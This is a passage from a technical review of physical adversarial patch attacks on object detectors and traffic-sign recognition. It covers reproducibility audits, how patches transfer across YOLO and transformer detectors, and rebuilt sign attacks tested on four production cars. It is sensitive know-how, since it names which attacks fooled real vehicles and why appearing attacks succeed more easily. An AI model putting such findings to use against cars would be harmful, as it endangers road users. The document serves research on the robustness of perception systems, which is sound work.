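| Olszewski and colleagues (2023) | 744 on machine learning, 2013–2022 | 298 (40%) | 44% of these ran; 20% gave the published results |
| Olszewski and colleagues (2025) | 2,009 on applied security, 2013–2023 | 579 (29%) | 35% of these ran; 78 papers (3.9%) had material that ran and was designed to reproduce results |
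| Olszewski and colleagues (2025), machine learning only | 324 | 115 (36%) | 39% of these ran |
| Chen | 104 on confirming vulnerabilities | 59 (57%) | 10 of 18 sampled completed their workflow, 11 after repairs to the software environment |
| Iversen and colleagues | 100 from NeurIPS 2025 | 87 | For 8 papers, the model located the code behind every result it traced |
| Abid | 2,226 from ICML 2026 | Not stated | 266 fully reproduced; 23% had a falsified or contested claim |
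| *SoK* (2022) | 34 on driving, from security conferences | 7 (21%) | Not run |

Of the 744 papers in the first row, 59 (8%) had code that reproduced their results. But an hour of debugging is very little. Hamon and Junklewitz needed far longer for one attack, and reproduced the digital part. These audits measure how easily a stranger can run the code, so many of the results whose code did not run may be correct.

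At the applied security conferences, the share of papers that came with code or other material rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023. Even an official check does not guarantee that code will run. The auditors could not run the code for about a quarter of 22 papers with a badge certifying that reviewers had reproduced the results. Independent teams can also get conflicting results from the same paper, as they did for 242 papers in the ICML exercise.

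Running the original code also repeats any mistakes in it. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) therefore tried to implement 255 papers without their authors' code, and argues that released code alone does not establish reproducibility. Hamon and Junklewitz found both the missing settings and the faults by combining the two approaches.

Physical attacks are less likely than others to have public code. In the driving survey, one of 12 works on sensor attacks had released its attack code, compared with more than half of the driving papers from vision and machine-learning conferences. The survey attributes this partly to hardware, which is harder to share than software. In the 2025 audit, Olszewski and colleagues could not run 57 artifacts because they lacked the necessary equipment or licences.

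### Details that decide a physical rebuild

Even when a repository runs perfectly, it produces only an image file, which still has to be printed and captured by a camera. None of these audits checked whether a paper describes its printing or its camera, so evidence about which omissions matter most has to come from the re-implementations. No study has varied the details one by one on the same attack, but some clearly matter more for the digital result and others for the printed one.

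Rebuilding an attack first requires the original model's weights, and training the same network again does not recover them. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) describes 16 identical training runs of a small image classifier, with accuracy ranging from 8.6% to 99.0%. At least one run must have failed to learn anything useful, but even successful runs can end with different weights and different weaknesses. Releasing the trained model avoids this problem, but only 17% of the artifacts in the 2023 audit included one.

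The transformation ranges matter almost as much because they define both the attack and the test. If a paper describes its patch only as "robust to viewpoint", a second team that gets weaker results cannot tell whether it has rebuilt a weaker attack or tested the same attack under harder conditions. GRAPHITE's drop from 75% to 55% shows how much these ranges can affect results. Such gaps are common. Of the 744 papers in the 2023 audit, 267 did not describe their models' settings.

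Placement error is easy to overlook because the usual objective omits it. The formula given earlier applies each transformation $t$ to the sign and the pattern together, $t(x+M\cdot\delta)$, so the pattern never moves relative to the sign. A person who attaches a sticker by hand may set it slightly crooked or too low. Hamon and Junklewitz recommend simulating this error separately. If a paper reports neither the placement tolerance nor how carefully the sticker was applied, a team whose own sticker fails can't easily tell whether placement was the cause.

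The printer and paper determine which colours reach the camera. Even an expensive printer did not print colours accurately enough for Biton and colleagues, so measuring how far the printed colours differ from the intended ones is more useful than naming the printer. The RP2 paper does mention its switch to photo paper, which readers could not have learned from the code.

The camera then changes the colours again. When Biton and colleagues photographed the same three prints with an iPhone, the overall difference from the digital patches was about a quarter smaller than with their stereo camera. Re-testing an identical print with another camera is therefore a slightly different experiment, and a camera built into a car may differ more than either.

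Some of the gaps are deliberate. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), another survey, leaves out code and details that would make physical sensor attacks easier to reproduce. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), on attacks against cars that share sensor data, releases the code, the trained weights and the result of every test case. It justifies the release on the grounds that the attacks targeted only simulated and research data. A team with a working print for a production car could not use that justification. Conference rules allow either choice. Under the NeurIPS checklist, reproduced in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for not including code, unless the code is central to its contribution. When authors have withheld details for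 safety, a failed rebuild is especially weak evidence against their attack, because a missing detail may be what made it work.

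## One pattern tested on many detector versions

A finished pattern is an image file, so researchers can paste it into photographs and run any number of detectors on them. This takes much less work than rebuilding an attack, and teams have done it with detectors as recent as YOLOv12. The patterns usually keep part of their effect on detectors that weren't used to compute them. How much they keep depends more on the detector's size, the test images and the method used to make the pattern than on the detector's version number. Few teams have repeated these tests with printed patterns, which have kept less of their effect on other detectors.

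### Why a pattern can fail on another model

Suppose detectors A and B give a stop sign in image $x$ the scores $s_A(x)$ and $s_B(x)$, and each reports the sign if its score exceeds a threshold. For a small change $\delta$ to the pixels, B's new score is approximately

$$s_B(x+\delta)\approx s_B(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla s_B(x)$$

An attacker who only has access to A makes a change of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers A's score fastest, $\delta=-\varepsilon\,\nabla s_A(x)/\lVert\nabla s_A(x)\rVert$. Substituting this gives the drop in B's score:

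$$s_B(x)-s_B(x+\delta)\approx\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla s_B(x)\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The drop depends on the size of the change, how sensitive B is to changes in general (the length of its gradient), and how far the two models are sensitive to the same changes (the cosine).

The table compares the original model with two possible successors, using a sign whose score is 3 above the threshold and a change of size 5.

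| Model | Pattern | Gradient length | Cosine | Drop in score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Its own | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | Sign missed |
| Retrained | Old | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | Sign detected |
| Retrained | New | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | Sign missed |
| Less sensitive | Old | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Sign detected |
| Less sensitive | New | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Sign detected |

Retraining lowered the cosine from 1 to 0.5. The old pattern needs a cosine of at least 0.75 to push the score below the threshold, so it no longer works on the retrained model, but a new pattern works as well as the old one did before retraining. On the less sensitive model, no pattern of this size works. The attack therefore fails on both successors in a fixed-object re-test, which reuses the old pattern. Only a regenerated re-test, which makes a new pattern for each model, can distinguish them.

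The margin of 3 applies to one view. A distant sign might clear the threshold by only 1.5, in which case the old pattern's drop of 2 would still hide it from the retrained model. A lower cosine can therefore reduce the per-frame success rate without bringing it to zero.

Even a modest cosine means that the models have a lot in common. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) used patches of 250 by 150 pixels with three colour values each, or 112,500 values in total. Two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. Some attackers compute one pattern against several surrogates at once. They are looking for a direction that has a positive cosine for all the surrogates, and they hope it will have one for the closed target too.

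For large patches, the formula is only a guide to intuition. It assumes a small change, whereas a patch replaces the colours underneath it completely and also covers part of the object. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a plain grey patch was enough to lower YOLOv2's average precision for people from 63.6 to 48.0. (Average precision, or AP, combines the share of objects that a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The maximum is 100, and a lower value means a more effective attack. The mean over several classes is called mAP, though many authors also use that name when they test only one class.)

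A patch computed on another detector sometimes works better than one computed on the target. A patch that Wu and colleagues computed on YOLOv2 lowered the AP of one version of Faster R-CNN to 21.1, while the patch computed on that version of Faster R-CNN lowered it only to 24.5. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, found the same thing on a larger scale with the detector YOLO-NAS, which was more vulnerable to patches from most other architectures than to its own. The formula rules this out for patterns of the same size, since a cosine cannot exceed 1. It does not account for the optimiser evidently finding good patterns more easily on some models than on others.

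### The same architecture, retrained

The smallest change a developer can make to a detector is to train the same design again. Wu and colleagues did this for four detectors. For each one, they computed a patch on the publicly available model and pasted it unchanged onto people in photographs. They then ran the edited photographs through both the public model and a copy they had trained from scratch.

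| Detector | AP without a patch: public / retrained | AP with a grey patch: public / retrained | AP with the patch computed on the public model: public / retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 / 62.7 | 48.0 / 47.1 | 10.7 / 7.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 / 74.5 | 65.6 / 57.5 | 17.8 / 36.1 |
| Faster R-CNN (R50-C4) | 78.7 / 78.7 | 45.9 / 49.6 | 24.5 / 24.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (R50-FPN) | 82.2 / 82.1 | 50.0 / 50.8 | 23.5 / 19.6 |

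In three of the four cases, the patch worked at least as well on the retrained copy as on the public model. The exception was YOLOv3, where the patch lowered AP by 47.8 points more than a grey patch did on the public model, but by only 21.4 points more on the retrained one. It therefore lost over half of the effect that came from the pattern itself. Wu and colleagues write that all the patches transferred well to the retrained models, which overstates the result for YOLOv3.

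The team trained only one copy of each detector, so it is unclear whether YOLOv3 is unusual or whether another training run would have given a different result. The retrained YOLOv3 was also weaker, with an AP of 74.5 on clean images compared with 81.6 for the original, so the two training procedures probably differed in more than their random starting points.

A vendor who retrains a model usually adds new data. Bayer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Staff and colleagues, who attacked detectors trained on separate sets of images and concluded that attacks transfer better the more the training data overlap, though they altered whole images instead of using patches. In Wu and colleagues' tests, patches computed on detectors trained on the COCO collection also fooled detectors trained on another, Pascal VOC. Changing the data therefore weakens transfer but does not necessarily end it. Changing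 the training data mattered much more for the small sign classifiers that Pavlitska and colleagues tested, even with newly computed patterns.

### Newer versions in the same family

Most of the evidence on newer versions comes from YOLO, a name that several teams have used for their detectors, so a higher version number does not always mean a revision of the previous design. Early results conflict on how well patches transfer from YOLOv2 to YOLOv3. Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch lowered YOLOv3's AP to 18.1, almost as far as a patch made for YOLOv3 did (17.8). *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) reports success rates of 10.5% to 13.8% on YOLOv3 for patches computed on YOLOv2 to hide a car. These rates are averages over camera positions, and the patches worked very well over one range of positions but poorly from the side of the car.

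Bayer and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They used the method Thys and colleagues published in 2019 for hiding people from YOLOv2, now usually called AdvPatch, to compute ten patches on each of 28 detectors, including several sizes of YOLOv7, v8, v9 and v10. They then pasted all 280 patches, unchanged, onto people in two image collections and ran every detector on the results.

The team had to adapt the method for newer versions. Like YOLOv2, YOLOv7 scores each candidate box for whether it contains an object, and the patch lowers the highest of these scores. For YOLOv8 and v9, the team lowered the highest class score instead. YOLOv10 has two sets of outputs during training, so they lowered the highest score in each. Re-testing a new version with a regenerated patch therefore involves some redesign, and a poor choice of score could make a vulnerable detector look robust.

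Patches transferred widely between the 28 detectors, and those computed on larger networks usually transferred better. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 networks produced the most transferable patches and were also the most resistant to patches from other designs. Testing YOLOv10 with an old YOLOv7 patch is therefore likely to understate its vulnerability, because patches computed on YOLOv10 itself are stronger.

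The results also depended on the images and the control patches. Patches of random noise barely lowered detection on INRIA, a collection of photographs of people, but lowered it much more on COCO, whose scenes are more complex. All 28 detectors were sensitive to a particular shade of mid-grey. Bayer and colleagues suspect this comes from training, where the same grey often fills the gaps between images. A grey patch may therefore be a less neutral control than it appears.

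*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, a 2026 preprint from the same institute, covers still newer versions. Its patterns consist of patches of flat colour, like military splinter camouflage. The optimiser can move the patches but has to keep to a fixed palette. The researchers computed patterns on one mid-sized network, YOLOv10b, and digitally dressed rendered people in them. They then ran various sizes of YOLOv9, v10, v11 and v12 on the images, without changing the patterns. As a control, they used random patterns in the same colours.

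On a scale from 0 to 1, AP was on average about 0.37 lower with the optimised patterns than with the random ones. The drop ranged from 0.18 on YOLOv9e to 0.51 on YOLOv10s. Neither version nor size alone explains the variation, since YOLOv9s, a smaller network of the same version as YOLOv9e, lost 0.50, while the small YOLOv12n lost only 0.27. The researchers point out that the smallest networks already scored about 0.20 lower than the largest on the random patterns, so their AP had less room to fall. They also advise caution about the transfer results, since all the patterns came from a single network.

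### Patches in driving images

People are usually small in images from a car's camera, so a patch on a person covers few pixels. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, using a method called P3A. They computed patches on ordinary photographs about 600 pixels wide, then pasted them onto people in COCO and in seven driving datasets whose images are at least 1,200 pixels wide. They computed each patch using a single surrogate detector and tested it unchanged on every detector.

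They also argue that mAP overstates the danger. If a patch splits the box around a pedestrian into several fragments, or shrinks it to the upper body, mAP falls even though the car would still detect a person. Their own measure, the practical attack success rate, is the share of images in which at least one person overlaps with no predicted box. The table gives this rate for patches computed on YOLOv2. T-SEA, an earlier attack from 2023, also aims to transfer from a single surrogate.

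| Detector | Random patch | AdvPatch | T-SEA | P3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (used to compute the patches) | 16.4% | 21.9% | 67.2% | 71.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 17.0% | 26.8% | 36.2% | 50.2% |
| YOLOv4 | 18.2% | 19.5% | 23.2% | 31.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 22.1% | 25.2% | 31.7% | 35.7% |
| YOLOv8 | Not reported | Not reported | 32.4% | 37.8% |
| YOLO11 | Not reported | Not reported | 40.5% | 45.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1% | 31.6% | 26.0% | 47.5% |
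| RT-DETRv2 | Not reported | Not reported | 33.4% | 42.2% |

P3A's success rate fell by more than half between YOLOv2 and YOLOv4, but YOLO11, from 2024, was easier to fool than YOLOv4, from 2020. Someone who had tested only v2, v3 and v4 would have expected the attack to become obsolete soon.

The success rates overstate P3A's effect, because a random patch already succeeds in 16% to 23% of the images on the older detectors. The measure is strict about what counts as missing a person, but one missed pedestrian in a crowd is enough for the whole image to count as a success. If random patches do about as well on the three newest detectors, P3A adds roughly 15 to 29 percentage points there.

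The Faster R-CNN row supports the complaint about mAP. The T-SEA patch lowered that detector's mAP to 53.4, compared with 82.5 for a random patch, which looks like substantial transfer. But it raised the share of images in which a person disappeared completely by only 3 percentage points over the random patch, while P3A, computed on the same surrogate, raised it by 24. A team that tried only T-SEA could have wrongly concluded that Faster R-CNN resists patches from YOLOv2 in general.

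Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested eight detectors against patches computed on each of them. Their method, TriPatch, lowers the detector's confidence, shifts its boxes, and interferes with the step that removes duplicate boxes. They pasted fixed patches onto people in INRIA and COCO, and treated the detector's output on the clean images as an mAP of 100. Every combination of patch and detector gave an mAP below 45.

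The table behind this claim is hard to use for individual pairs of detectors because its header places the attacked detectors in the rows, while the text places them in the columns. On INRIA, a patch from YOLOv2 lowered YOLOv9's mAP to 0.31 if the header is right, or to 15.67 if the text is. The text is more plausible, because the header would imply that a patch from YOLOv2 beats nearly every detector's own patch by a wide margin. Patches carry over between YOLOv2 and YOLOv9 on either reading, but the comparison has no grey or random patch, so some of the drop may come simply from covering people up.

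### Detectors with a different architecture

In some early tests, patches did not transfer to a completely new architecture. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* reports that its YOLOv2 patches failed against Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which work in two stages like Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues found that transfer between the two types depended on which detector was the surrogate and which was the target. Their YOLO patches worked well on Faster R-CNN, but the patch trained on one Faster R-CNN variant lowered YOLOv3's AP only to 57.6, compared with 65.6 for a plain grey patch.

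Transformer detectors differ more, because they use a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of an image instead of relying mainly on filters that each look at a small area. In Cao and colleagues' tests, this gave no clear protection against fixed patches. P3A patches from eight non-transformer surrogates succeeded in 34% to 46% of images on RT-DETRv2, compared with 35% to 43% on YOLOv8. Bayer and colleagues found the earlier RT-DETR more resistant to patches from YOLOv7 and v8, though less so to those from YOLOv9 and v10. Patches computed on RT-DETR itself transferred poorly to other detectors.

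*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test that regenerates the attack for each detector architecture. Its program can only submit images to the detector and read the confidence scores. For every image and every detector, the program searches for a new patch and a place to paste it, and enlarges the patch only when progress stops. The attack succeeds if the confidence in the main object's class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less.

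The program succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with the transformer YOLOS. The Faster R-CNN figure needs some caution because the published results also give a typical fall in confidence of only 0.075 for that detector, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of success. Because the program makes a new patch for each photograph, these rates apply to a stronger attacker than one who has to print a single pattern and leave it on the road.

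*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a study of defences, tested the other extreme, patches made for image classifiers rather than detectors. It pasted them into COCO images without recomputing them and ran five detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 to v11. The patches lowered mAP by 3.0 to 4.4 points. Adding natural image noise increased the total loss to between 16 and 21 points, but the comparison does not include noise without a patch, so most of the extra loss could come from the noise.

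### Older patches in later tests

AdvPatch is the older attack that appears most often in these comparisons, and its results vary widely. According to MohajerAnsari and colleagues, the original 2019 study reported that the patch lowered YOLOv2's AP for people from 100 to 25.5. In Cao and colleagues' driving images, a fixed AdvPatch from YOLOv2 hardly did better than a random patch. AdvPatch was much more effective in the other two comparisons, by Yan and colleagues and by Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*). All three comparisons used digitally pasted patches.

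| Study | Pattern | Test images | mAP with AdvPatch | mAP with a control patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Fixed, from YOLOv2 | COCO and seven driving collections | YOLOv2: 76.3; YOLOv5: 80.7 | Random: 81.7; 83.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Computed on YOLOv5s | COCO | YOLOv5: 25.2; SSD: 37.5 | Grey: 58.9; 56.9 |
| Yan and colleagues | Apparently computed anew on each detector | INRIA | YOLOv2: 5.7; YOLOv8: 16.2; YOLOv9: 15.8 | Not reported |

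The 2019 patch in the first row was almost as weak on YOLOv2, the detector it was made for, as on the newer detectors, so the change of detector cannot be the main reason it failed. More likely reasons are the driving images, in which people are small, and the way Cao and colleagues handled the older patches. They used the original patches where they could get them and otherwise rebuilt the method from its paper.

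The last row suggests that the AdvPatch method still works on YOLOv8 and v9 when someone computes a new patch for them. Yan and colleagues do not explicitly say that they computed new patches, but the figures for their own method come from patches tested on the detector they were made for, and the older methods were presumably tested the same way. Bayer and colleagues' 280 patches also suggest that the method still works. It has thus lasted through at least four further generations of YOLO on pasted images, whether or not the original printed patch still works.

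Zhu and colleagues' results also show that a new attack may add little. Their method, AdvAD, computes one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. SSD, an older detector, was the only one in the main comparison not used to compute the patch. AdvAD lowered SSD's mAP on COCO to 32.1, compared with 37.5 for AdvPatch. On Pascal VOC the scores were closer, at 26.3 for AdvAD and 28.8 for AdvPatch, and on YOLOv5 AdvPatch did slightly better than AdvAD.

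The same team also tried other pairs of surrogates. SSD's mAP was 21.0 when the team paired SSD with YOLOv5, 29.0 when they paired it with Faster R-CNN, and 32.1 when SSD was not a surrogate. The attack therefore lowered SSD's mAP by 3 to 11 points less when SSD was not a surrogate. But a patch computed on SSD and Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv5's mAP further (to 28.2) than a patch computed on SSD and YOLOv5 itself (33.1). Differences of a few points between attacks may therefore reflect luck in the optimisation as much as a better method.

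### From pasted to printed patterns

Yan and colleagues conclude from their table that "fundamental vulnerabilities persist across architectural improvements". This is well supported for pasted patches, because Bayer and colleagues reached a similar result without proposing a new attack. Most of the other tables come from teams that designed a patch to transfer, chose the test and ran the rival methods themselves, so the size of their reported advantage over those methods is less reliable than the finding that patches transfer at all.

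The detectors in these tests may also resemble each other more than they resemble a commercial one. Bayer and colleagues and *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* both use only detectors with public weights trained on COCO. If attacks transfer better between models with overlapping training data, these results probably overstate how well the same patterns would work against a detector that a carmaker trained on the company's own recordings.

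Results with printed posters weaken the claim further. Wu and colleagues printed ten posters, including control patterns, and photographed people holding them at 15 locations, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. They ran several detectors on the resulting 630 images, which included photographs without a poster. The YOLOv2 poster was the most effective overall. It did poorly when turned upside down, so its effect came from the specific pattern and not just from its colours or from covering the body.

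However, the posters barely affected the R50-FPN version of Faster R-CNN, although the digitally pasted YOLOv2 patch had lowered its AP from 82.2 to 21.5. The digital results therefore badly overestimated the printed attack on that detector. The training images also mattered. A patch computed on INRIA photographs did very well in print against YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors than the one computed on COCO. INRIA is still the usual training set for such patches, including those of Cao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues.

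Wu and colleagues also printed the patterns on clothes and took 360 photographs. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time, but did not work well against other detectors. FCOS, which had been the most vulnerable to the posters, largely withstood the clothes. The team suggests this is because the shirts looked more like the clothing in FCOS's training images. Printing a pattern on a different material can therefore reverse which of two detectors is more vulnerable.

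To find out why the attack weakened, Wu and colleagues placed small printed patches on printed photographs of people and photographed the result. The patches on these "paper dolls" worked only slightly better than the large posters, even though the prints were accurate. The team therefore attributes the loss mainly to the camera's processing, limited resolution and compression.

The newer studies include much less evidence from printed patterns. Cao and colleagues fixed an A4 print to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. With P3A, the small detector YOLOv4-tiny missed the pedestrian for up to 2.3 seconds at a stretch, compared with 0.4 seconds for AdvPatch and 0.3 for T-SEA. It detected the pedestrian reliably with a blank sheet. The long gap began when the car was less than 4 metres away, a distance it would cover in about 0.3 seconds at 50 km/h, so whether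 the detector had found the pedestrian earlier would matter more.

Yan and colleagues tested prints from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, which is closer than most driving situations, and did not report how the prints performed across detector versions. Zhu and colleagues report high success with printed patches but illustrate it only with photographs. Biton and colleagues compute patches through a camera instead of digitally. They tested their patches on several detectors, with ten runs per object, and the stop sign results varied between detectors.

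The camouflage patterns from 2026 exist only on a screen so far, and printing could make them less effective by changing their colours. When the researchers changed the palette but kept the shapes, the patterns did no better than random ones. Changing a single colour had a smaller effect, but could still shift AP by about 0.17. Even an expensive printer drastically altered some of the colours in Biton and colleagues' patches, so the average drop of 0.37 is not yet good evidence of how a printed uniform would perform.

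## Published sign attacks tested on production cars

Anyone can download the detectors in these comparisons, but a production car combines a camera, a detector and other software that outsiders cannot inspect. A tester usually sees only a symbol on the dashboard. Two early studies reported that printed signs had fooled a real car, but each tested a single vehicle. Wang and colleagues later rebuilt three published attacks and tried them on four cars. Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, 2 worked in every run and the other 28 never did.

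One likely reason is that many cars remember a sign once they have detected it, so a sticker has to hide the sign during the whole approach, but the results from the four cars only partly fit this explanation.

### Claims from single cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive security unit of Harman, a car electronics supplier, reported what they believed was the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system. They chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognised no others, and they wanted to make a car misread one limit as another, for instance 50 km/h as 100.

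The researchers computed patterns on their own classifiers, trained on German speed limit signs, and expected fewer than 5% to work on the car. Printing hundreds of full-size signs to find those would have been expensive, so they first displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed the screen from various angles and distances, and ran a second classifier on the photographs. About 100 signs fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the clean sign correctly. The researchers picked some of these by hand and printed them.

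The team drove past the prints for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert and recorded the system's output from the car's internal data network. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The 40% figure excludes the many patterns the team had already discarded, so it is not the method's success rate.

The 40% also depends on what the team counted as a success. They counted a sign if the car recognised the false limit or if the system froze for about a minute, which sometimes happened for reasons they could not determine. They recorded a failure if the car ignored the sign, although a hiding attack aims for this result. The figure is therefore hard to compare with later ones.

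In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Jia, Lu and colleagues attacked a detector instead of a classifier. Their method, usually called FTE, blurs the simulated views and lowers their resolution to imitate a camera in a moving car. They trained YOLOv5 on a Chinese collection of road signs and computed several patterns, including one to hide a 40 km/h sign and one to make a false 5 km/h sign appear. In video from a car driving at 20 to 30 km/h, the hiding pattern succeeded in 96.5% of 824 frames and the false-sign pattern in 60.5% of 630.

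The hiding pattern also succeeded in 71% to 98% of frames on four other detectors, all trained on the same images, while the appearing pattern succeeded in only 12% to 55%. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* says the hiding pattern did better because it only has to erase a sign's features, whereas an appearing pattern has to imitate them.

The team then drove a 2021 car past two altered 40 km/h signs. They had designed one to hide the sign from the detector and the other to make the detector give it any wrong label. The car could read only speed limits, and displayed a limit only after passing the sign. It did not display 40 after passing either altered sign. The team later confirmed to Wang and colleagues that it had tried each attack only once. A 2024 study that tested an appearing attack on one Tesla model also tried it only once.

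### Three attacks, rebuilt

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether any published attack worked on commercial systems in general. They concentrated on hiding attacks and chose the three methods that had transferred between detectors in physical tests: RP2, FTE, and the method from Zhao and colleagues' *Seeing isn't Believing*, which Wang and colleagues call SIB. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted all three teams. They then compared their results with the published ones, using the same type of target model and the same distances.

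| Attack | Published success rate | Rebuilt attack | Published success rate on other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% |

Two of the rebuilt attacks came within three points of the original, and the third did much better. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to settings and photographs, which they could not match exactly. These figures suggest the rebuilt attacks were good enough that, if they fail in later tests, poor replication is not the obvious explanation.

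They then used two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to compute new patterns for an American stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. For stop signs, they used publicly available versions trained on COCO. For speed limit signs, they trained both detectors on ARTS, a collection of American road signs. Three methods, two surrogates and two signs gave 12 altered signs to print. The re-test therefore used regenerated patterns, but the surrogates may have had little in common with the detectors in the cars.

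The selection excluded attacks that had never transferred in a physical test, including SysAdv, from *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). In that paper, five of the same six researchers had already studied how hiding attacks affect the whole driving system rather than only the detector.

### Four cars on a parking roof

The team borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, labeled C1 to C4 to conceal the manufacturers. C1 could read only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both. This gave five pairs of car and sign, with six patterns for each.

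The researchers tested on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and used a light meter to keep the lighting similar. Each run started about 50 metres from the sign, beyond the range at which the car could detect a clean one. They drove at 5 mph, the maximum allowed there, and ran every combination three times.

The researchers judged success by what the dashboard displayed when a driver would need it. A stop sign should appear on the display before the car passes the sign. The cars displayed a speed limit only once they were halfway past the sign, which makes sense because a new limit applies from that point. An attack failed if the correct sign was displayed on time, even if the pattern had fooled the detector for most of the approach.

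| Car | Sign | Clean sign displayed | Patterns that hid the sign in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |

The two successful patterns were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5. Both methods failed on the same car and sign when the surrogates were swapped. A team with only one surrogate would have seen one method succeed and concluded that the other did not work.

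Transfer rates between public detectors poorly predicted results on the cars. FTE had by far the highest published transfer rate but failed in all ten of its combinations. RP2 had the lowest, yet it hid the stop sign from C2 in every run.

Wang and colleagues contrast the overall success rate of 6.67%, or 2 of 30 combinations, with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 51.6% is an average of per-frame rates, while the 6.67% counts combinations in which the whole attack worked. An attacker who knows which car to target can also print all six patterns and keep the best. By that measure, the published methods defeated one of the five sign-reading functions tested.

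The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This is too high because the team counted every car sold by five brands, one of which it did not test, and treated a single model as representative of its brand.

The failure of FTE on all four cars shows that its success on the 2021 car was no basis for expecting it to work on others. It does not refute the original test, because Wang and colleagues used different cars and signs, and surrogates trained on different data.

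### Cars that remember a sign

While looking for reasons for the many failures, the team discovered spatial memorization, a design in which a car remembers a sign from the moment of detection until it has passed the sign's position. Wang and colleagues demonstrated it with a simple experiment:

1. They parked the car and showed it a clean sign at the roadside ahead for 1 or 3 seconds.
2. They hid the sign and waited for 20, 40 or 60 seconds.
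3. They drove past the place where the sign had been and watched the display.

If the car had stored a stop sign, the symbol would stay on the display until the car passed the sign's location. A stored speed limit would appear only after the car passed it, although there was no longer a sign to read. C1 never behaved this way, but C2, C3 and C4 did in every trial, even when the sign had been visible for only 1 second and the car had then waited 60 seconds.

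Many vision systems keep tracking an object after losing sight of it, but typically for no more than about 3 seconds. A car that retains a sign detection for a minute while stopped, then clears it on passing the sign's location, is evidently storing that location.

If a car stores the signs it detects, a pattern meant to hide a sign must work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect and store that sign, while a pattern meant to make a false sign appear only has to work once.

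### From single frames to a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas. Suppose a detector can see a clean sign from a distance $d$, the car drives at speed $v$, and it needs a time $t$ to detect and store a sign. The car then has $m=d/(vt)$ opportunities to store the sign on its way. The researchers divide the approach into $n$ distance ranges and measure the per-frame success rate in each, written here as $h_i$ for a hiding attack and $a_i$ for an appearing attack. The estimated success rates for the whole system are

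$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{\,d/(nvt)}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The exponent is the number of opportunities within each distance range. SysHA is the product of the rates because the hiding attack must succeed every time. SysAA is 1 minus the probability that the appearing attack fails every time.

For example, a car at 25 mph covers 30 metres in about 2.7 seconds. If it needs 0.54 seconds to store a sign, it has five chances to do so over that distance. With a per-frame success rate of 50% in all five segments, a hiding attack works in $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of approaches, and an appearing attack works in $1-0.5^5$, or about 97%. At 90% per frame, the hiding attack works in 59% of approaches and the appearing attack in practically all of them.

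An average over the whole approach can be even more misleading if the success rate varies with distance. A pattern that never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half averages 50%. It would always fail as a hiding attack, because the car would have stored the sign before the pattern took effect, but it would always succeed as an appearing attack.

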